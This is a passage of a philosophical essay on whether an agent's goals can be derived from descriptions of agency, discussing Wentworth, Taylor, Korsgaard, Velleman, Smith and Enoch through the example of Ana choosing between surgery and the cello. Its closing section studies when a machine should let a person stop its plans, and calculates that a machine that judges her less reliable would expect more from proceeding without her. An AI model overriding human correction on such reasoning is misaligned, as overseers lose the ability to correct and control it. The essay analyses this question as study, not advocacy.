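### Starting from description

The same dispute appears in agent foundations, where one branch studies the ideal agent and another studies agents as they are. In *The Plan*, John Wentworth sets out a descriptive programme that aims for a theory covering bacteria, cats, markets and trained neural networks. One problem on his list is how to use an atom-by-atom scan of a person's brain, body and surroundings to calculate what the person wants.

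In a comment on this programme, Wentworth wrote that people who start from prescriptive principles tend to miss basic questions, such as what a goal is. He had seen no sign that people who start from description would miss any key principle. He knew of philosophical arguments to the contrary, but didn't expect them to lead to any significant technical problem.

One of his examples of what the prescriptive approach misses concerns *broad optima*, which are good designs that remain good if we alter them slightly. A prescriptive theory gives no reason to prefer a broad optimum to a narrow one that scores equally well. But suppose a narrow optimum covers one in every thousand possible designs and a broad one covers 200 in every thousand. A search that starts from a random design and only improves it locally is 200 times as likely to end up at the broad one. We should therefore expect evolution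 and machine learning to produce systems with the features of broad optima, whether or not those features are ideal.

Another example is the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to bet. Suppose a gambler wins an even-money bet 60 per cent of the time. To maximise her expected winnings, she should stake everything on each bet, but her chance of having any money left after ten bets would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Under the Kelly criterion, she stakes 0.6 − 0.4 = 20 per cent of her money each time, which makes it grow fastest in the long run. This may not be what every gambler ought to do, since people can want different things from gambling. But most people who have become rich after thousands of bets will have bet roughly this way.

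Wentworth's view seems plausible as a claim about how agents work, and neither Gibbard nor Enoch gives us much reason to reject it. If normative judgements are plans, a scan of Ana's brain could reveal which plans she has. If there are normative truths of Enoch's kind, a description would leave them out. But Enoch bases his case for them on our need for them in deliberation, not in explaining behaviour. A scientist might predict everything Ana does without mentioning them.

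The difficulty comes when someone has to use the description. The second step of Wentworth's plan is to build an AI that correctly learns human values and optimises for them. If that AI scans Ana before she has decided, the correct result may be that she loves both careers and hasn't decided how to choose between them. Even with a complete scan, the AI would still need to know what to do for her. It could leave the choice to her, help her think, or weigh the careers by how strongly she loves each one now. Its designers have to pick one of these options, and it is hard to see how a more detailed scan could determine which.

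### Norms for believing anything

Jessica Taylor, who has also worked on agent foundations, questions whether we could begin with pure description. She argues that every "is" claim relies, explicitly or implicitly, on at least one "ought" claim.

Her main example is a plate on a desk. I believe the plate is there because I see it and trust my eyes and brain to give me accurate information. If I ask why I trust them, I can say that what I see usually fits with what I touch and remember, but then I am trusting my memory. I can doubt one part of my mind only by using other parts. Taylor says I am treating these parts as tools, and that anyone who uses a tool expects it to do its job as it ought to. I also do some of the work myself, such as paying attention and noticing contradictions. So I must accept that I ought to do that work properly, or give up the beliefs that depend on it.

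When critics asked for something more exact, she sketched a proof about any reasonable agent that reflects on its beliefs:

1. The agent believes some claim, and believes that it believes it.
2. It therefore believes that this belief came from a system that works well, and that the agent itself is an essential part of that system.
3. So it believes that it is doing its own part well.
4. Doing it well is a narrow target that nobody hits reliably by accident, so the agent believes that it is trying to do its part well.
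5. To try to do something is to have a *set-point*, a condition that the agent acts to make true.
6. If a coherent agent believes that it has this set-point, then it has it.

She uses "I should do this" to mean that the speaker has such a set-point. The proof would then show that an agent with justified beliefs about the world also accepts some claims about what it should do.

One critic objected that a computer program can derive theorems from the axioms of arithmetic without any "ought". Taylor replied that her argument doesn't apply to the program because it can't ask where its axioms came from. A mathematician who relies on the program can ask this, and she has to follow many norms before she is entitled to trust it, such as checking that it is the program she thinks it is and that she is reading its output correctly.

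Another objection was that cats seem to form useful maps of their surroundings without worrying about what they ought to do. We could say that a cat implicitly thinks its eyes ought to work, but that seems no less contrived than saying something similar about a rock. Taylor answered that cats probably aren't reflective enough for the argument to cover them. But if we do attribute beliefs to a cat, the best interpretation of how it avoids the furniture is that it believes its eyes are informing it about the world.

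Her critic then pointed out that only some systems have internal states that can be consistently read as an accurate map of their surroundings. Which systems do is a matter of fact that involves no norms. He added that most people have mostly accurate beliefs and hardly ever think about where those beliefs came from, so limiting the claim to reflective agents greatly weakens it.

Taylor replied that beliefs have to fit with what we think about their sources. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that a shop is open, and you ask a friend who says "yes" to every question. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is open, given his answer, is (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1), which is still 50 per cent. You can't coherently believe that he always says "yes" and also become certain because of his answer. Her critic accepted that these beliefs would clash, but observed that an animal may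 have no beliefs about its sources and so avoid the clash.

The critic seems right about animals, but Ana is the kind of agent Taylor has in mind. She has read a forecast of her own choice and is asking whether to believe it. To do this well, she must accept that she ought to consider the psychologist's record, including any failures he has left out. If Taylor is right, anyone in Ana's position already accepts some norm and doesn't have to derive her first one from facts alone.

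A third objection is that these norms are merely conditional. "If you want accurate beliefs, check your proofs" is advice about means, which even an instrumentalist can accept. Taylor thinks her claim is stronger, because anyone who has justifiably concluded that a proof is correct must already have been trying to check it, and so can't treat the norm as advice for people with some other goal. But this shows only that the person had the goal of getting the proof right, not that they ought to have had it, unless "ought" simply means having a set-point. Several of Taylor's critics suspected that her use of "ought" implied more than her argument had established.

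Taylor's argument also doesn't show that factual claims are really about norms. O'Shea describes the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's idea of a pure empirical description, which "simply says what things are" and never what they ought to be. People can describe things well or badly, so norms apply to describing, but what they describe need not be normative. An astronomer ought to calibrate her telescope, but her report that Mars has two moons isn't about what she ought to do. Wentworth could therefore accept most of Taylor's argument. He would have to follow norms in working out his theory, and the theory could describe those norms as set-points that some agents have.

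### How far the norms of inquiry reach

Taylor tries to extend her argument from private thinking to how we treat other people. She imagines 100 bureaucrats who keep a company's accounts one after another. They all decide in the same way, and none knows his place in the sequence. Suppose falsifying the accounts is worth 1 to each of them, and knowing how much money the company has is worth 5. If a bureaucrat falsifies the accounts, he can infer that those before him did too, so he can't trust the accounts and gets only 1. If he leaves them alone, he can infer that the others did too, and he gets 5. His respect for the truth would then require him to be honest.

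This depends on the bureaucrats being alike. If those before him made their decisions independently, falsifying the records gives him 1 more whatever they did. One critic called the set-up contrived and added that mathematics has little fraud because other people can check the proofs, an explanation that doesn't require mathematicians to reason like the bureaucrats. I agree that most real liars can't infer much about their predecessors from their own lies. Many mathematicians would be horrified to fake a proof, but they could explain this by their love of mathematics.

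Even without this extension, norms of inquiry rule out some ways of living. Ana can't coherently adopt a policy of believing whatever is most comforting and also trust the beliefs she forms that way. She could still decide to give up some of her ability to find things out, perhaps by taking a drug that would make her forget her uncle's death. Taylor allows that people can sacrifice the truth in this way, though they undermine their own beliefs by doing so.

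Few final goals require such a sacrifice. Taylor says the norms constrain what an agent does without determining it, and that she isn't claiming every norm an agent needs for its inquiries is correct. A paperclip maximiser needs accurate measurements of its steel, and may take more care over them than most scientists would. The Ana who becomes a surgeon has to read scans without seeing only what she hopes to see, and the Ana who becomes a cellist has to listen to recordings of herself just as impartially. If either of them took up counting the bricks in the hospital, the norms of inquiry would require her not to count any brick twice, but wouldn't require her to stop counting.

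## Deriving goals from what it is to be an agent

While Jessica Taylor looked for norms that anyone with justified beliefs must already accept, constitutivists look for norms that anyone who acts at all must accept. They hope that a correct account of agency will yield standards for choosing goals that apply to Ana whatever she wants. If they succeed, we could derive what agents should pursue from a description of agents, without a separate bridge principle.

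Their argument usually has this form:

1. Every action has a *constitutive aim*, an aim without which it wouldn't be an action.
2. The aim sets a standard by which actions succeed or fail.
3. Agents can't avoid acting.
4. So every agent has reason to meet the standard.

The usual model is a game such as chess, which Ferrero (2009) discusses in detail in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*. Trying to checkmate the opponent by legal moves is part of playing chess. A player who leaves her queen undefended for no reason has made a mistake by a standard she took on just by playing, and nobody has to convince her separately that she should try not to lose. But the standard has no authority over people who have no reason to play. For example, a cleaner who lifts the pieces off the board to dust it hasn't made an illegal move.

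The third step is meant to remove this limit by showing that Ana can't give up acting the way she can give up chess. If she refuses to choose a career, refusing is also something she does. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls acting our "plight" for this reason.

### Making sense to oneself

J. David Velleman thinks the constitutive aim of action is self-understanding. In *Responses to Critics* (2014), he recalls an example of someone who cries uncontrollably, then settles down to have a good cry. Her grief hasn't changed, but she now knows what she is crying about and sees that crying makes sense. If she hadn't been able to think of anything to cry about, her tears would have tapered off. Velleman holds that her behaviour became an action when this understanding began to guide it.

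The drive to understand ourselves works on our other motives and doesn't replace them. Velleman compares it to the aim of belief. We try to believe things only if they are true, but we don't try to believe as many truths as we can. Similarly, we try to do things only if they make sense, but we also need some other motive for doing them.

Phil Clark objects that action doesn't require any general aim of this kind. A man cooking shrimp Alfredo might want only to understand what he is doing with the shrimp. Velleman replies that such a narrow aim couldn't explain how we choose between alternatives. Before the man decides what to cook, he aims to do whichever thing makes more sense, and that aim can't be about shrimp in particular. If this is right, the general aim is already guiding Ana before she picks a career.

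Velleman supports the theory with experiments in social psychology. People induced to say something often come to believe it, and those induced to choose something often come to want it. People also act out emotions that an experimenter has led them to think they have. This is good evidence that we try to keep our behaviour consistent with our picture of ourselves, but not that every action depends on our doing so. Someone might book a skydiving lesson because it is unlike her. Velleman could answer that wanting to surprise herself makes sense of the booking. But if any motive is enough to make an action intelligible, the standard is very easy to meet.

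### Unifying oneself

Korsgaard thinks the constitutive aim of action is unity, that is, we act in order to constitute ourselves as unified agents (summarised in Walden, 2018, *Morality, Agency, and Other People*). Suppose Ana is worried about money, loves the cello and wants to go to bed. If the strongest of these feelings simply moved her body, something in her would have produced the movement, but she wouldn't have acted. To act, she has to decide which feeling to follow, and she does this by adopting a principle.

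The principle has to cover more than the present moment. If Ana adopted a new one whenever she acted on a different impulse, she would be no more unified than someone with no principles. Korsgaard concludes that Ana must act on principles she could will as universal laws, as Kant's *categorical imperative* requires. Otherwise, on Korsgaard's view as reported in *New Shmagency Worries* (Leffler, 2019), Ana is a mere heap and not an agent.

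Korsgaard also uses Kant's idea that humanity is the power to set ends. *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency* (Walden, 2018) discusses an essay in which Kant imagines the first human being. He follows instinct like any other animal until he goes against it in some trivial matter and discovers "a capacity to choose a way of life for himself". Instinct had directed him to particular objects, but now he can want infinitely many things and doesn't know how to choose among them. Kant thought the power to set ends deserves respect wherever it occurs, and that we must never treat people merely as means.

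Fyfe (2023), in *Constructing Our Moral World*, sets out how Korsgaard gets from choosing an end to respecting other people:

1. When we freely choose an end, we must regard it as worth choosing.
2. We can't think that the end has this worth in itself, so we must think that our choosing it gives it worth.
3. We therefore regard our own power of choice as a source of value.
4. If we regard our own power of choice in this way, we are committed to regarding everyone else's in the same way.
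5. So we are committed to valuing the choices of all agents.

Fyfe's example is Mike, a well-paid IT worker who pretends to be a firefighter so that a nearly bankrupt barber will cut his hair for free. Mike treats his own wish to save money as a reason, but the barber's wish to earn money as an obstacle.

Fyfe defends Korsgaard but considers the fourth step the most problematic. Mike could stop at the third and value only his own choices, which Fyfe compares to Jean-Paul Sartre's existentialism. Similarly, a father who hangs his daughter's drawings on the fridge because she made them isn't committed to hanging up everyone's. The argument from unity has a similar gap, because a principle that covers the whole of Ana's life need not apply to anyone else. David Enoch would reject the second step, since on his view surgery may have been worth choosing before anyone chose it.

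### What an ideal agent would want

Michael Smith starts from kinds of things that we can rank once we know what they are. For example, a heart is an organ whose function is to pump enough blood around the body, so we can rank hearts from best to worst and call some defective. In *From Knowledge of Our Existence to Normative Knowledge*, Smith (2018) calls such a category a *goodness-fixing kind* and concludes that there is no completely general gap between facts and values.

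Smith then looks for a goodness-fixing kind that we can know we belong to without experiments. Like Descartes, he imagines someone asking whether she knows anything. She wants to find out, and she satisfies this desire by thinking. She can therefore know that she is an agent, which Smith defines as anything with the capacities to know the world it lives in and to satisfy its desires. The best agent has both capacities and exercises them fully.

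Smith is an ideal-adviser theorist, so he thinks Ana's reasons depend on what her ideal self would want. He argues in other work that every ideal agent must have certain desires, whatever else it wants. Suppose Ana is so keen to become a surgeon that she starts to believe the exams are easy. Her capacity to satisfy her desires is now interfering with her capacity to know things. An ideal agent must want not to interfere with its own knowledge in this way. It also relies on its later selves to finish what it starts, so it must want to help them keep and use their capacities. Smith sees no principled reason for these desires to be limited to the agent's own later selves. He concludes that we all have reason to help other agents exercise their capacities and not to interfere with them.

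The last step is doubtful for much the same reason as Korsgaard's fourth. Ana can't become a surgeon unless her later selves can still think and act, but she doesn't need a stranger on another continent to be able to do so. That seems to be a principled reason for an agent to treat their later selves differently from strangers.

### Why be an agent?

In *Agency, shmagency* (2006), Enoch imagines a *shmagent*, a being very like an agent but without the constitutive aim of agency. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that it isn't really acting, it can reply, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." It is happy to perform "shmactions". Enoch concludes that we need a reason to be agents rather than shmagents, and that the aim of agency can't provide one, just as the rules of chess can't give anyone a reason to play.

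Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. Agency has the "largest jurisdiction", because playing chess, giving it up and doing anything else on purpose are all exercises of agency. It is also closed under reflection. Asking whether there is a reason to be an agent is itself an exercise of agency, because asking for reasons is part of what agents do, whereas we can ask whether to play chess without playing it. So nobody can raise Enoch's question from outside agency. A being that was indifferent to reasons might say the same words, but it wouldn't be asking the question.

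People can still deliberately stop being agents, for example by taking a sleeping pill. But someone deciding whether to take the pill is acting as an agent, because she is weighing reasons and working out means. A woman forced at gunpoint to play chess may only pretend to play, since her aim is to stay alive. But she pretends intentionally, which takes agency, so anyone who pretends to be an agent is one.

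In *Shmagency revisited* (2011), Enoch answers that the shmagent stands for a problem we have ourselves and was never meant to be a real opponent. Suppose a philosopher publishes a paper arguing that philosophers corrupt their thinking by writing papers instead of books. She may be a hypocrite, but others who write papers still have to answer her argument. Enoch also denies that being inescapable gives an aim authority. He describes a man who thinks patriotism is unjustified but can't help caring how his country's tennis team does in the Davis Cup. The fact that he can't stop caring doesn't show that he should care.

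According to Leffler, Ferrero accepts that someone who is already an agent can ask whether to be one, and claims only that nobody can ask this from outside agency. His reply is convincing, but it doesn't settle Ana's question, because she is asking from inside. She doesn't want to stop being an agent, but she can wonder whether an aim she can't get rid of should guide her choice of career. To show that it should, constitutivists seem to need the principle that we have reason to achieve our inescapable aims, and the case of the reluctant patriot is a reason to doubt that principle.

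Constitutivists could say that this principle is part of what agency is. But according to a review of Velleman's book *How We Get Along*, norms built into agency may be just as puzzling as norms built into the world. A theory of agency that includes claims about what agents have reason to do can provide standards for choosing goals, but it is no longer purely descriptive.

Leffler argues that the question of whether to be an agent is still a problem for Korsgaard when it is asked from outside agency. He imagines Martians whose behaviour comes from ordinary beliefs and desires. They are intelligent, weigh facts for and against their options, and can explain their decisions. Nothing in their minds commits them to universal principles, so on Korsgaard's theory they aren't agents. But they seem to have reasons, and they can ask whether they should become agents in her sense. If Korsgaard called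 them agents of another kind, she would be admitting that an agent need not be committed to the categorical imperative.

Evan Tiffany had earlier made the related objection that the agency we can't escape is too minimal to support strong norms. Leffler thinks Tiffany assumes what constitutivists deny, because they hold that any real agency involves much more than this minimum. But constitutivists need to show that it does, and the Martians make this harder. Ferrero's defence doesn't help, because it relies only on a general idea of agents as beings who respond to reasons and can ask for and give them. He leaves it to others to derive particular norms from this idea.

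Smith can avoid much of this debate because his theory is about what ideal agents would want, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone can escape being one. Leffler asks instead why we should follow the desires of an ideal agent rather than one that is good enough, just as a knife can cut bread without being perfectly sharp. He describes an adviser, a version of himself, who prefers lasagne to macaroni cheese, macaroni cheese to carbonara, and carbonara to lasagne. These preferences are circular, so the adviser isn't perfectly coherent. But he likes spaghetti Bolognese more than any of the three, so the circularity never affects what he cooks. It isn't obvious that a perfectly coherent adviser would give better advice about what to eat.

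### Surgery or the cello?

Suppose constitutivists can answer all these objections. In chess, the aim of checkmate makes some legal moves better than others. Would a constitutive aim of action likewise make one of Ana's careers better than the other?

Velleman's standard seems the most likely to do this, because under it she should choose whichever career makes more sense. Becoming a cellist would fit how she has been spending her evenings, but becoming a surgeon would also make sense, given that her uncle died on the operating table. The cello may fit her past slightly better, but that is a weak reason to choose it when she is wondering whether to change her life. And if people come to want what they have chosen, either career will make more sense once she has started it.

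The same standard can also favour bad goals. A lifelong swindler who suddenly became honest might baffle himself and everyone who knew him, whereas another fraud would be in character. In *How We Get Along*, Velleman accepts a limited version of this point. He calls practical reasoning "pro-moral" but doesn't think it requires us to act morally.

Korsgaard's standard rules out more, including the scheme of the cello teacher who plants a love of the instrument in Ana. He treats her power to set ends as a tool for his own ends, and Korsgaard could condemn that even if Ana ended up happy. But the standard permits Ana to become either a surgeon or a cellist, because she can pursue either career without using anyone in this way and on a principle that others could share, such as developing a talent that benefits people.

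Korsgaard's argument is also little help to someone who is still undecided. If choosing surgery is what makes it worth choosing, then Ana can't find out which career is worth more by comparing them before she chooses. Korsgaard can reply that Ana's existing commitments should guide her, but Ana is committed both to music and to preventing deaths like her uncle's.

Smith's standard may favour surgery slightly. A surgeon who repairs a child's heart protects her ability to learn and act more directly than a string quartet does. But if this difference decided Ana's choice, it would probably rule out surgery too, since she might protect more people by working on clean water or vaccines. If the reason to help others is only one among many, she may be able to satisfy it as a cellist by treating people well and giving away some of her money. Smith's definition of an agent doesn't determine how much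 weight this reason has. The ideal Ana's remaining desires come from the actual Ana, whose desires are divided between surgery and music.

In his dissertation, *The Constitution of Constitutivism*, Leffler (2019) defends his own constitutivist theory. He argues that ideal agents' desires give us all reason to cooperate with other cooperative agents, so that each of us can satisfy our desires. Ana can learn something from this about how to treat the people she works with, but she still has to supply the desires.

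Kant's description of reason suggests why these theories leave so much open. As Walden explains, a squirrel functions well as an agent if its instincts lead it to forage, nest and breed as squirrels do, so a zoologist could say a lot about how it should live. On Kant's account, reason lets us question our instincts but doesn't give us new ones to replace them. We are rational agents partly because our nature doesn't fix our way of life. So we should expect a correct account of agency to explain why Ana has to choose a career, but not which one she should pick.

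Elijah Millgram doubts that agency has a fixed nature. He compares theories of action to styles of computer programming, which programmers invented to solve problems. It would be silly to argue about which style is metaphysically necessary. Perhaps people have likewise invented several ways of organising action, and could invent more. Walden finds some of Millgram's arguments inconclusive, but suggests that "agency" may be like "art", a category whose nature people never stop disputing. If so, constitutivists have no settled account of agency from which to derive standards.

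All three standards therefore rule out some goals, and some ways of pursuing others, but leave many incompatible lives open to an agent. This is still a significant result if the arguments succeed, because the man in Hume's example who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger would be making a mistake on both Korsgaard's theory and Smith's.

### Machines that respond to reasons

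Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, want designers to build machines that can reason about what their ends should be. They start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's objection to the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective, which is that engineers, like King Midas, may get exactly what they asked for and regret it. Russell proposes that machines instead try to learn what people want, and remain uncertain about it. Wright and Sparks reply that people sometimes want things that aren't good. They think a machine should respond to reasons for adopting an end, and that a machine that efficiently pursues pointless ends isn't really intelligent, even if people want those ends.

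This looks like a constitutivist argument, since it treats responding to good reasons as part of what intelligence is. The same reply applies. A paperclip maximiser could go on making paperclips even if we told it that it wasn't really intelligent. Ferrero might say that such a machine raises no philosophical challenge, but it could still harm us by using us as raw material.

However, if designers can build a machine to care about reasons, they don't have to persuade it to. They still have to decide what it should count as a reason, and they can't derive that from a definition of intelligence. Wright and Sparks suggest learning from other fields that have moved away from purely instrumental views of rationality. They don't claim that machines could have the kind of freedom Kant had in mind.

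Their proposal also changes how much a machine should defer to people. Suppose a machine is considering a plan to enrol Ana at medical school. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If it lets Ana stop the plan, and she always stops it when it is bad and never when it is good, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine therefore has a reason to let her decide. But if she judges the plan correctly with only a probability q, the expected value of asking her is

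0.6 × q × 10 + 0.4 × (1 − q) × (−10) = 10q − 4

This is greater than 2 only if q is above 0.6.

If the plan's value depends on what Ana wants, she will often be a better judge of it than the machine, though perhaps not while she is undecided. But if it depends on what she has good reason to do, as Wright and Sparks propose, she could know exactly what she wants and still be wrong about the plan's value. To estimate q, the machine would then need its designers to give it a way to tell which of her past choices were good.
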